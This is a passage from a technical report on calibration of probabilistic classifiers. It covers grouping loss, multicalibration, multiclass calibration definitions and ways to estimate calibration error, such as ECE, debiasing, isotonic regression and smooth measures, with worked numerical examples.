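$$S = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,(x-\rho)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,(\rho-q)^2}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,q(1-q)}_{\text{irreducible loss}}.$$

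Refinement error is the sum of grouping loss and irreducible loss. For the patients, the calibration error is 0, the grouping loss is 0.04 and the irreducible loss is 0.17, for a total of 0.21. Other proper scores use their own divergences instead of squared differences. Under the logarithmic score, the grouping loss is 0.102 and the irreducible loss is 0.509, which gives a refinement error of 0.611.

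Refinement error can be high for two reasons. Irreducible loss comes from the limits of the input, so only better evidence can lower it. Grouping loss comes from information in the input that the classifier does not use, as when a forecaster reads the barometer but still forecasts the base rate. Recalibration cannot lower refinement error, so it cannot lower either loss.

Grouping loss is hard to measure because most inputs occur only once, so nobody observes $q$. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2023) estimate a lower bound on it in *Beyond calibration*. Among cases with similar confidence, they use some to divide the network's internal representation of its inputs into regions where accuracy seems to differ. They then measure the accuracy in each region on the remaining cases. The spread of these accuracies gives a lower bound because it misses any variation within a region.

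Chance alone makes measured accuracy differ between regions, so the estimate of grouping loss needs a correction. If two regions both have a true accuracy of 0.7 and hold 50 cases each, the true grouping loss is zero, but the uncorrected estimate will be about 0.002 on average. With five cases each, it will be about 0.02, half the true grouping loss for the two groups of patients.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in modern networks for both images and text, especially when the test data differed from the training data. A network whose reliability diagram looks good after recalibration can therefore still give misleading probabilities for recognizable types of input. The estimate of grouping loss is a lower bound, so a low value does not rule this out.

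### Calibration within groups

One remedy is to require calibration within many groups at once. Dawid's theorem allows for such checks, because almost any rule can be used to select the days to be checked. He gave the example of a forecaster who treats rain as independent from day to day and states $(r+1)/(n+2)$ after $r$ wet days out of $n$. Suppose wet and dry days are equally common, but 80% of wet days are followed by another wet day. The forecast then settles at 0.5, which is calibrated over all days but too low for days after rain.

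Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, turned this into a goal for training classifiers, mainly out of concern for fairness. They start from a collection of groups, which may overlap, such as women, people over 60 and women over 60. A classifier is *multicalibrated* if, within every group and for every forecast $x$, the observed frequency is within a small tolerance $\alpha$ of $x$, with an exception for combinations too rare to check. In outline, the algorithm works as follows:

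1. Start with any classifier, even one that always says 0.5.
2. Search for a group and a forecast for which the observed frequency is off by more than $\alpha$.
3. Change the forecast for those cases to their observed frequency.
4. Repeat until the search finds nothing.

In the patient example, a search that includes the second group shows a frequency of 0.5 where the forecast is 0.7, and the forecast for that group is corrected to 0.5. Only the first group still has a forecast of 0.7, so an ordinary calibration check over all patients now reveals the other error, and that group's forecast is raised to 0.9. Each correction lowers the Brier score by 0.02. Together they reduce it from 0.21 to 0.17 and eliminate the grouping loss.

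The same arithmetic shows why the algorithm stops. Correcting a share $\gamma$ of all cases by more than $\alpha$ lowers the Brier score by more than $\gamma\alpha^2$. A classifier that always predicts 0.5 starts with a score of 0.25, and the score cannot go below zero. If $\alpha$ is 0.05 and the algorithm ignores combinations with less than 1% of the cases, it makes at most 10,000 corrections, and usually far fewer. Multicalibration also does not have to reduce accuracy, since every correction improves the score.

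The algorithm needs enough cases in each combination to estimate a frequency there. By a standard bound, estimating one frequency to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 740 cases. Doing this for a million combinations at once takes about 3,500 cases in each, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of combinations. But if a combination makes up 1% of the data, getting 3,500 cases of it takes about 350,000 cases in all. The corrections also depend on earlier results, so the algorithm needs fresh data for later rounds or safeguards against fitting the noise in data it has already used.

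Searching the groups can also take a lot of computation. The algorithm can check every group on a short list, but a rich collection, such as every group that a small decision tree can define, is too large to check one by one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the search is then essentially as hard as finding a rule in the collection that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance, which is a well-known learning problem. The guarantee also covers only the groups in the collection, so if the two groups of patients differ in a way that none of those groups captures, the forecast of 0.7 passes every test.

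*Decision calibration* is a weaker requirement. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim, Sahoo and colleagues, 2021) requires only that people who act on the forecasts can correctly predict their own average loss. The classifier with the two groups of patients meets this requirement. If treatment adds a loss of 0.6 and prevents a loss of 1 when the disease is present, a doctor who trusts the 0.7 will treat everyone and correctly expect to reduce the average loss by 0.1 per patient. Treating only the first group would reduce it by 0.15, so a doctor can predict the loss correctly without making the best decision. The weaker requirement helps when there are many classes, because the amount of data needed to calibrate the whole list of class probabilities can grow exponentially with the number of classes. For decision makers who choose among a limited number of actions, Zhao and colleagues'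 recalibration algorithm needs an amount that grows only polynomially.

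## What calibration means with many classes

A classifier that sorts photographs into $K$ classes assigns each photograph $K$ probabilities, one per class. With two classes, one probability is enough because the two sum to 1. With three or more, a researcher has to decide which of the probabilities must match the observed frequencies, and which cases to group together when checking them.

*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from self-driving cars. For the same image, one classifier gives "no creature" a probability of 0.9 and "person" 0.1, while another gives "no creature" 0.9 and "animal" 0.1. Both make the same prediction with the same confidence, so a check that uses only confidence treats the two outputs as identical, even though a car may need to react differently to a possible pedestrian than to a possible deer.

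### Three definitions

Let $f(X)$ be the classifier's vector of class probabilities for an input $X$, $f_k(X)$ its probability for class $k$, and $Y$ the true class. The classifier predicts $c(X)$, the class with the highest probability.

*Full calibration* requires the whole vector to match the observed frequencies:

$$P\bigl(Y = k \mid f(X) = x\bigr) = x_k \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every vector } x.$$

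The condition for calibration is still $\rho(x) = x$, but $x$ and $\rho(x)$ are now vectors instead of numbers. If the classifier gives some images 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.1 for fox, then 70% of those images should show dogs, 20% cats and 10% foxes.

*Class-wise calibration* checks each class separately:

$$P\bigl(Y = k \mid f_k(X) = s\bigr) = s \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every } s.$$

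Of all the images with a 0.2 probability of cat, 20% should show cats, however the classifier divided the other 0.8.

*Top-label calibration* checks only the predicted class:

$$P\bigl(Y = c(X) \mid f_{c(X)}(X) = s\bigr) = s \quad \text{for every } s.$$

Of all the predictions with confidence 0.7, 70% should be right, whichever classes the classifier predicted.

Papers use different names for these kinds of calibration. Full calibration is also called "canonical", "joint", "strong" and "distribution" calibration. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) uses "marginal calibration" for the class-wise kind. Many papers call top-label calibration "confidence calibration", and some of them reserve "top-label" for a stricter requirement.

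### DeGroot and Fienberg's weaker notions

DeGroot and Fienberg discussed events with several possible outcomes in the last part of their 1983 report, which appeared in print in 1986. They defined a well-calibrated forecaster as one who is fully calibrated. They considered this demanding, so they also defined three weaker properties. Suppose the possible outcomes are light rain, heavy rain and a dry day, and a forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

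- *Marginal calibration* merges the outcomes into groups and checks only the totals. If the groups are "rain" and "dry", it must rain on 90% of the days with this forecast.
- *Conditional calibration* checks the split within one group. Of the rainy days with this forecast, two thirds must have light rain.
- *Partial calibration* requires $\rho(x) = x$ only for some of the forecasts, such as those that give heavy rain at least 0.5.

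For a group $I$ of outcomes, the first two conditions are

$$\sum_{i \in I} \rho_i(x) = \sum_{i \in I} x_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\rho_i(x)}{\sum_{j \in I} \rho_j(x)} = \frac{x_i}{\sum_{j \in I} x_j} \quad \text{for } i \in I.$$

Full calibration implies all three properties. Conversely, a forecaster who gets every group total and every split within the groups right is fully calibrated, because multiplying the two conditions gives the condition for full calibration.

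Marginal calibration with the groups "class $k$" and "everything else" is similar to class-wise calibration but stricter. It pools only days with the same complete forecast, whereas class-wise calibration pools all days with the same probability for class $k$. A forecaster who is marginally calibrated for each class against the rest is fully calibrated. Top-label calibration has no counterpart among the three, because the class it checks changes from one forecast to the next.

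If two forecasters are fully calibrated and one is at least as refined as the other, both facts remain true however the outcomes are grouped. However, DeGroot and Fienberg could not find a set of two-group comparisons that would establish refinement for the full list of outcomes.

### Which notion implies which

Full calibration implies both class-wise and top-label calibration. If a class occurs with frequency $s$ after every vector that gives it probability $s$, it also occurs with frequency $s$ over all those vectors together. The same averaging applies to the predicted class. Neither class-wise nor top-label calibration implies full calibration, and neither implies the other.

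A classifier can be class-wise and top-label calibrated but not fully calibrated. In this example, the classifier makes six forecasts, the orderings of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, equally often. Vaicenavicius and colleagues use the same construction with errors twice as large.

| Forecast (light rain, heavy rain, dry) | Observed frequencies |
|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.65, 0.25, 0.1 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.35, 0.05, 0.6 |
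| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.15, 0.55, 0.3 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.55, 0.15, 0.3 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.25, 0.65, 0.1 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.05, 0.35, 0.6 |

All six forecast vectors differ from the actual frequencies. In the first three rows, light rain is 0.05 more frequent than forecast and heavy rain 0.05 less frequent. In the last three rows, these errors are reversed. A forecast of 0.6 for light rain occurs in the first and fourth rows, where the frequencies are 0.65 and 0.55, so the average is 0.6. The errors also cancel for every other number and class. The confidence is always 0.6, and the predicted class is right 60% of the time on average.

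DeGroot and Fienberg warned that a forecaster who is calibrated for "rain" against "no rain" may no longer be calibrated once rain is divided into several outcomes. The classifier in the table gives the correct total probability of rain in every row, but after the first forecast, 72% of the rainy days have light rain, rather than the 67% the forecast implies.

They also defined a property that rules such cases out. A forecaster is *local* if the frequency of each outcome depends only on the probability the forecaster gives it, not on how the forecaster divides the rest. For a local forecaster, class-wise calibration implies full calibration, because the outcome has the same frequency for all the vectors that class-wise calibration pools. The classifier in the table is not local, because when it gives light rain 0.6, the frequency of light rain depends on whether heavy rain gets 0.3 or 0.1.

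Top-label calibration alone guarantees much less. Suppose a classifier predicts "dog" for half its images and "cat" for the other half, always with confidence 0.8. It is right for 90% of the dog predictions and 70% of the cat predictions, which is 80% overall, so it is top-label calibrated. But the images it gives a dog probability of 0.8 are dogs 90% of the time, so it is neither class-wise nor fully calibrated. This can happen even when dog and cat are the only classes. With two classes, only full and class-wise calibration coincide, although Vaicenavicius and colleagues and Silva Filho and colleagues state that all three notions do.

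Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, object to top-label calibration for this reason. A patient who hears that they have a certain disease with probability 0.6 wants to know how often that diagnosis is right. From top-label calibration, they learn only how often the classifier is right when it names any disease with confidence 0.6. Gupta and Ramdas group predictions by the predicted class as well as by confidence, and they use the name "top-label" for this stricter requirement instead. The dog-and-cat classifier fails the stricter requirement, but the weather classifier still passes.

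They found the problem in a real network (ResNet-50) on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy was close to the average confidence of 0.545, but accuracy was about 0.2 for one predicted class and 0.9 for another. Those two figures come from few images, since about 92% of all predictions had a confidence of at least 0.9. In that top range, the overall gap between confidence and accuracy was only about 0.01, but for one predicted class it was about 0.05. That class accounted for roughly 800 of the 10,000 test images, so chance is an unlikely explanation for its gap.

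The last case is a classifier that is class-wise but not top-label calibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues construct one with 40 inputs:

| Forecast | Inputs | Number in each class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 10 | 4, 2, 4 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 10 | 3, 4, 3 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 10 | 5, 5, 0 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 10 | 2, 7, 1 |

The first class gets a probability of 0.4 in the second and third rows, and 8 of those 20 inputs belong to it, which matches the forecast. But 0.4 is the highest probability only in the first two rows, where the predicted class is correct for 7 of 20 inputs, or 35%. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) describes top-label calibration as the weakest notion. It is usually the easiest to satisfy, but this example shows that class-wise calibration does not guarantee it.

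### Adding up classes

Class-wise calibration can also fail people who need a combined probability. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, point out that if the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" are each calibrated, their sum need not be a calibrated probability of "cat or dog". With three classes the sum is safe, because it is 1 minus the probability of the third class. Four classes are enough for trouble, as in this example with four equally common forecasts:

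| Forecast (cat, dog, car, boat) | Observed frequencies | Animal: forecast | Animal: observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.35, 0.05, 0.15, 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.35, 0.45, 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Each class on its own is calibrated, but every probability of an animal is off by 0.1.

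### Why full calibration is hard to check

Most researchers check top-label calibration, which *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) calls the most common form. ECE, the usual measure of calibration error, normally means the top-label version. This check is attractive partly because it needs only one list of confidences and outcomes, however many classes there are, while a class-wise check needs one list per class.

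Checking full calibration requires grouping inputs that received the same probability vector, and with many classes there are too many possible vectors. If the classifier rounds every probability to a tenth, there are 11 possible vectors for two classes, 66 for three, 92,378 for ten and about 20 million for twenty. The test set for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, contains only 10,000 images. Gupta and Ramdas consider full calibration infeasible to verify with even four or five classes. Vaicenavicius and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into three groups before drawing a reliability diagram, an approach close to DeGroot and Fienberg's marginal calibration.

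Gopalan and colleagues prove that no cleverer test avoids the difficulty in general. Their argument compares two classifiers that use the same huge set of forecasts, each equally often:

1. For the first classifier, nature draws the true class afresh each time, with the probabilities in the forecast. This classifier is fully calibrated.
2. For the second, nature draws the class once for each forecast and repeats it whenever that forecast returns. Every observed frequency is then 0 or 1, so this classifier is far from calibrated.
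3. Until some forecast appears twice, the two produce data with exactly the same distribution, and no test can distinguish them.

The first repetition among $N$ equally likely forecasts typically comes after about $\sqrt{N}$ cases (the birthday paradox). $N$ can grow exponentially with the number of classes $K$, and then $\sqrt{N}$ does too. A test needs at least $(c/\alpha)^{(K-1)/2}$ cases, for some constant $c$, to tell a calibrated classifier from one at distance $\alpha$ from calibration once $K$ is large enough. This bound describes the worst case. Real classifiers often put nearly all the probability on one class, so their forecasts are less spread out.

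Decision calibration is a compromise that needs far less data than full calibration, but Gopalan and colleagues show that the computation is probably intractable. They propose a requirement that covers the total probability of any set of classes, such as "cat or dog", but tolerates small shifts in the forecasts. For a fixed tolerance, the data and computing time it needs are polynomial in $K$. *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under $\ell_p$ Error* (2025) defines a range of error measures between one that needs exponentially many cases and one that needs polynomially many.

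### When the event is "my answer is right"

A top-label check reduces a problem with many classes to a single yes-or-no event, that the classifier's answer is right. This is often the only event available for a language model that can write any answer, since there may be no fixed list of classes. The theory for two outcomes applies to each model on its own, with the model's accuracy as the base rate $\mu$. But two models with different answers are forecasting different events. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) make the same point about scores for detecting a model's mistakes in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*. These scores are not comparable across models because each model "induces its own binary classification problem".

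DeGroot and Fienberg's refinement does not directly apply to comparing the confidence of classifiers with different accuracies. A calibrated forecaster's average forecast equals the base rate, which here is the classifier's accuracy, and noise that preserves calibration cannot change that average. If one calibrated model is right 90% of the time and another 50%, such noise cannot turn either model's confidence into the other's.

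Scores can mislead in the same way. Suppose the first model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. The second gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and is right on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Both models are calibrated, and both have a Brier score of 0.09. But the second model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones very well (its resolution is 0.16), while the first model's doesn't separate them at all (its resolution is 0). The first model gets the same score only because it is right more often, on 90% of its answers rather than 50%.

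*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) studies how far this affects comparisons between language models. If a model with accuracy $a$ gives every answer the same confidence $q$, its ECE is $|a - q|$. A model that is always 100% confident therefore has an ECE of 0.1 if 90% of its answers are right and 0.4 if 60% are. Across 40 comparisons of model pairs on five sets of questions, the more accurate model usually looked better calibrated, and the difference in accuracy had a correlation of −0.67 with the difference in ECE.

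This is fair as a measure of overconfidence, because the less accurate model's claim of 100% is further from the truth, and someone relying on its confidence should know that. But the ECE does not show that the more accurate model is any better at judging its own answers.

Yang and colleagues try to remove the effect of accuracy in three ways. Two of them often reversed the ranking of the two models. One keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, and the other reweights one model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy matches the other's. Both methods select or weight cases by their outcomes, which can make a calibrated forecaster look bad. Suppose one model is right on 90% of questions and always gives a confidence of 0.9, and another is right on 60% and always gives 0.6. Both are calibrated. Reweighting the first model's answers to an accuracy of 60% gives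 it an ECE of 0.3, against 0 for the second, so the second looks better. If the first model is right wherever the second is, keeping only the shared outcomes gives the first an ECE of 0.04 and the second 0.26, so the first looks better.

The third method pools both models' answers to each question and asks each model for the probability that each answer is right. Both models then forecast the same events with the same base rate, so refinement applies again if they are calibrated. This method tests how well a model judges answers it is given, which may differ from how well it judges an answer it has just produced. Yang and colleagues note that a model may also favour its own answers.

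Classifiers with a fixed list of classes do not need a pool. A proper score evaluates the whole vector of forecast probabilities against the true class, which is the same for every classifier. The base rates are the class frequencies in the data.

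## Measuring calibration error from data

The earlier examples all stated the observed frequency $\rho(x)$, but for a real classifier it is unknown. A network's outputs hardly ever repeat, so each observed frequency in a test set comes from a single case and is 0 or 1. Suppose a network gives 10,000 photographs slightly different confidences, all near 0.8. Even if the network is calibrated, the average distance between these confidences and the observed frequencies will be about 0.32.

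Most researchers want to know the average absolute distance,

$$\mathbb{E}\,|x-\rho(x)|,$$

which will be called the *true calibration error* here. To estimate it they have to combine cases whose forecasts are similar but not equal, and this works only if $\rho$ is nearly the same for all of them.

### Expected calibration error

The usual way to combine cases is to put them in bins, as in a reliability diagram. Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014), in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, reduced the diagram to two numbers, though later papers usually cite their 2015 article *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. The calculation has three steps:

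1. Group the test cases as for the diagram, for example into ten bins of equal width, with average forecast $\bar{x}_b$ and observed frequency $\bar{y}_b$ in bin $b$.
2. Take the gap $|\bar{y}_b - \bar{x}_b|$ in each bin.
3. Average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases $n_b$, to get the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The largest gap is the *maximum calibration error* (MCE).

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|\bar{y}_b-\bar{x}_b|, \qquad \text{MCE} = \max_b |\bar{y}_b-\bar{x}_b|.$$

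Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues considered two-class problems and defined the event as a case belonging to the positive class. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) changed the event to "the prediction is right", so that the gap is between confidence and accuracy. Machine-learning researchers adopted this version, which measures top-label calibration. The two versions can differ even with two classes. For the earlier dog-and-cat classifier, whose errors on the two classes cancel, the newer ECE is zero and the original is 0.1.

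Here is an example with 100 answers from a model that uses three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The ECE is 0.10 and the MCE is 0.15. If wider bins merge the first two rows, those 50 answers have an average confidence of 0.67 and an accuracy of 0.66. Their gap is 0.01, and the ECE falls to 0.08, though the model and its answers are the same.

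Several theoretical papers use "ECE" for the true calibration error and call the estimate "binned ECE". In this report, ECE always means the estimate.

### How noise and bins distort ECE

Wide bins make ECE too low. The model in the example was underconfident at 0.55 and overconfident at 0.75, and these errors cancelled when the rows were merged. With unlimited data, ECE cannot exceed the true calibration error, because the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. For the same reason, merging bins can only lower ECE or leave it unchanged.

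With limited data, random variation has the opposite effect and raises ECE, even for a calibrated model. In a calibrated bin of 100 forecasts at 0.5, the share of events has a standard deviation of 0.05, so its expected gap from 0.5 is about 0.04. Gaps in different bins do not offset each other because ECE averages their absolute values. If 1,000 calibrated forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected ECE is about 0.03 with ten bins and 0.1 with a hundred. With 10,000 forecasts and ten bins, it is about 0.01. A calibrated model with the same 100 confidences as in the table would have an expected ECE of about 0.05, half the actual model's ECE.

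The maximum calibration error (MCE) is even more sensitive to sampling noise. A calibrated bin with five forecasts at 0.5 has an expected gap of 0.19. In a large test set, this bin adds almost nothing to ECE, but it may well determine the MCE.

Narrower bins reduce cancellation but add noise. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proves that ECE converges to the true calibration error if $\rho$ has a bounded slope, the data grow without limit for each fixed set of bins, and the bin widths then shrink to zero. Some papers call ECE inconsistent, which is correct when the number of bins is fixed in advance, as it usually is. According to Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, the best number of equal-count bins for estimating the curve $\rho$ grows in proportion to the cube root of the number of cases. If ten bins are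 best for 1,000 cases, about 22 are best for 10,000.

Few users choose bins this way, and the choice of bins can change the result. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three very different diagrams. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) cites two studies of neural networks, by Nixon and colleagues and by Minderer and colleagues, in which the number of bins affected which of two models looked better calibrated.

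ECE also does not measure refinement. If the model in the table had given all 100 answers a confidence of 0.73, which is its overall accuracy, its ECE would have been zero for any choice of bins.

### Better bins

*Equal-count bins* hold the same number of cases each instead of having the same width. This helps when most confidences are near 1, as they often are for neural networks. Ten equal-width bins may then put nine tenths of the cases in the top bin, where errors can cancel, and leave a handful in each of the others. Noise is roughly similar across equal-count bins, but the bins can be very wide where forecasts are sparse. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that equal-count bins are still unstable, typically because many cases share a forecast that falls on a bin boundary.

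*h-calibration* (2025) computes several variants of calibration error. One uses "sweep" binning, which chooses the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. A dip in accuracy suggests that the bins are too small.

*Debiasing* subtracts the expected contribution of luck. It works on squared gaps, and replaces each one with

$$(\bar{y}_b-\bar{x}_b)^2-\frac{\bar{y}_b(1-\bar{y}_b)}{n_b-1}.$$

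The second term is an unbiased estimate of the variance of $\bar{y}_b$. In the example, the weighted average of the squared gaps is 0.0125 before the correction and 0.0062 after it, so about half of the measured error is what would be expected from chance. The contributions of the first two rows become negative because their gaps are smaller than chance alone would typically produce. Debiasing does not correct for errors that cancel within a bin.

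Squaring the gaps makes an unbiased estimate possible. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows that no unbiased estimator exists for the absolute distance, even in the simplest case. Suppose a classifier always predicts 0.5 and the event has an unknown probability $\theta$, so the true calibration error is $|\theta-0.5|$. The expected value of any estimator based on $n$ outcomes is a sum over the possible numbers of events $j$. Each term is a constant times $\theta^j(1-\theta)^{n-j}$, so the sum is a polynomial in $\theta$. But $|\theta-0.5|$ is not a polynomial, because it has a sharp corner at 0.5. The squared distance $(\theta-0.5)^2$ is a polynomial, and it can be estimated without bias from two or more outcomes.

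Another option is to change the classifier instead of the estimator. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* fits a smooth recalibration function and then rounds its output to a limited set of values, each used about equally often. Each value then has many cases, so the calibration error can be estimated efficiently, which is not possible for the unrounded output. Rounding loses some refinement, but little if there are many values.

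### Kernel estimates and isotonic diagrams

A *kernel estimator* estimates $\rho$ at each forecast without bins, by averaging the outcomes of all the other cases and giving the most weight to those with the closest forecasts. It then averages the distance between each forecast and its estimated $\rho$. Popordanoska and colleagues developed a version in 2022 that also handles whole vectors of class probabilities, and it converges to the true calibration error as data accumulate. The user must choose a *bandwidth*, which sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. A large bandwidth smooths away real errors, as wide bins do, and a small one fits noise, as narrow bins do. Computing time grows with the square of the number of cases because the estimator compares every case with every other.

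Dimitriadis and colleagues let the data choose the bins. They assume only that the frequency of the event never falls as the forecast rises, and find the non-decreasing curve that fits the outcomes best. This is called *isotonic regression*, and it is also a common way to recalibrate classifiers. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes it:

1. Sort the cases by forecast and start with each outcome as its own estimate.
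2. If an estimate is higher than the next one up, merge the two groups and give them their average.
3. Repeat until no estimate is higher than the next.

For forecasts of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 with outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, only the second and third outcomes are out of order. Averaging these two gives estimates of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The Brier score is 0.172 for the original forecasts, 0.100 for these estimates and 0.240 for the base rate of 0.6. As in Siegert's version of Murphy's decomposition, the calibration error is $0.172-0.100=0.072$ and the resolution is $0.240-0.100=0.140$.

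No other non-decreasing curve fits the same data better, whichever proper score is used. The two components are never negative, and the method needs no tuning. As the number of cases $n$ grows, the mean squared error of the curve shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/3}$ for continuous forecasts and to $1/n$ for forecasts with a few fixed values. However, the method uses the same outcomes to fit the curve and to measure the distance, so it counts some luck as calibration error. In the five cases, it changes the forecast of 0.8 to 1 on the evidence of two wet days.

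The Niamey forecasts show how useful the split can be. All four methods forecast the same 92 days:

| Forecasting method | Brier score | Calibration error (squared distance) | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| European weather centre's ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Climate record | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Statistical model based on past data | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

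Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.244, better than the raw ensemble. The ensemble runs 52 simulations and forecasts the share in which it rains. The isotonic estimate of the frequency was 0.481 whenever between 21 and 42 of them had rain, so differences between forecasts in this range were uninformative. The last two methods have almost the same calibration error, but the statistical model has better resolution.

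### When a tiny change makes the error jump

Suppose half of all days are wet, and a forecaster gives a 0.499 probability of rain on every dry day and 0.501 on every wet day. The true calibration error is 0.499, but if the forecaster rounds both numbers to 0.5, it drops to zero. Błasiok and colleagues use an example like this to argue that the true calibration error is a flawed target, because an arbitrarily small change in the forecasts can change it by almost 0.5. ECE has the same problem. With ten equal-width bins, a boundary at 0.5 separates the two forecasts and the ECE is 0.499, while with 15 bins both forecasts fall in the middle bin and the ECE is zero.

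Błasiok and colleagues propose a different target, the *distance from calibration*. It is the smallest average change in the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated:

$$\min_{g\ \text{calibrated}} \mathbb{E}\,|f(X)-g(X)|.$$

In the example, the distance to the nearest calibrated forecasts is 0.001. This distance never exceeds the true calibration error. *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024) proves this by replacing each forecast with the observed frequency of the event when that forecast was given. The new forecasts are calibrated, and the average change is exactly the calibration error, so the nearest calibrated forecasts are at most that far away.

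The distance from calibration depends on the inputs, because a calibrated $g$ may treat two cases differently even if $f$ gave them the same forecast. It therefore cannot be computed from forecasts and outcomes alone, even to within a constant factor. Błasiok and colleagues prove that the best possible guarantee is quadratic, so a true distance of 0.01 may be indistinguishable from one of around 0.1. They identify three computable measures that stay within polynomial bounds of the distance.

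*Smooth calibration error* starts from another way of writing the true calibration error. Let $y$ be the outcome and let $w$ be any function of the forecast with values between $-1$ and 1. The true calibration error is the largest possible value of

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[w(x)\,(y-x)\bigr],$$

which the function reaches by being 1 wherever the forecasts are too low and $-1$ wherever they are too high. In the example, $w$ has to jump from $-1$ at 0.499 to 1 at 0.501. Smooth calibration error forbids such jumps by requiring that $w$ change no faster than $x$ does. The two values of $w$ can then differ by at most 0.002, and the error is about 0.0005. A linear program finds the best $w$ for a given data set.

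*Interval calibration error* keeps the bins but randomizes their width and position, then adds the average bin width to the result, so that it is an upper bound on the distance from calibration. Błasiok and colleagues advise anyone who must use ordinary ECE to shift all the boundaries together by a random amount and add the bin width. With 15 bins, the added width is 0.067, more than the entire calibration error of many classifiers.

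*Laplace kernel calibration error* multiplies the errors $y-x$ of every pair of cases, weights each product by $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance between the two forecasts, and takes the square root of the average. Two cases with errors in the same direction raise it, and nearby cases with errors in opposite directions lower it. The more familiar Gaussian kernel does not give the same guarantee.

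Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced a related measure, *smooth ECE*, in 2024. It spreads each case's error over nearby forecasts with a Gaussian kernel, adds up the errors at each point, and averages the absolute values. The method sets the kernel's bandwidth equal to the resulting error, so the user does not have to choose it. The smoothed errors can also be drawn as a reliability diagram.

| Measure | Forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501 | Forecast of 0.5 |
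|---|---|---|
| True calibration error | 0.499 | 0 |
| ECE, 10 equal-width bins | 0.499 | 0 |
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 0 | 0 |
| Distance from calibration | 0.001 | 0 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Laplace kernel calibration error | 0.016 | 0 |
| Smooth ECE | 0.02 | 0 |

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) lists four desirable properties of a calibration measure: low values make forecasts safe to act on, it can be estimated efficiently, small changes in the forecasts change it only slightly, and it extends beyond two classes. The true calibration error has only the first property. Smooth calibration error has the first three, and no known measure has all four.

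Whether the jump is a fault depends on what the measure is used for. Someone who noticed the pattern in the example could replace 0.499 with 0 and 0.501 with 1, lowering the Brier score from 0.249 to zero. The true calibration error reflects this possible improvement, unlike the distance from calibration. The distance of 0.001 is a sensible measure of how far the forecasts are from ones that could be trusted, but it is badly misleading as a measure of how much recalibration could gain. For neural networks, this gain matters only if such a pattern can be learned from data, and fine differences between forecasts seldom carry that much information.

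### V-ECE

Calibration error is also the loss that the best recalibration would remove, so one can estimate it by recalibrating the forecasts and seeing how far the loss falls. The original method works only for distances that come from a proper score, such as the squared distance. The absolute distance does not come from any single proper score. It would need an entropy curve with a corner at every forecast, and a concave curve is smooth almost everywhere. Berta and colleagues get around this by using a different score for each forecast, with a corner exactly there. For two classes, their estimator *V-ECE* then comes down to a simple procedure:

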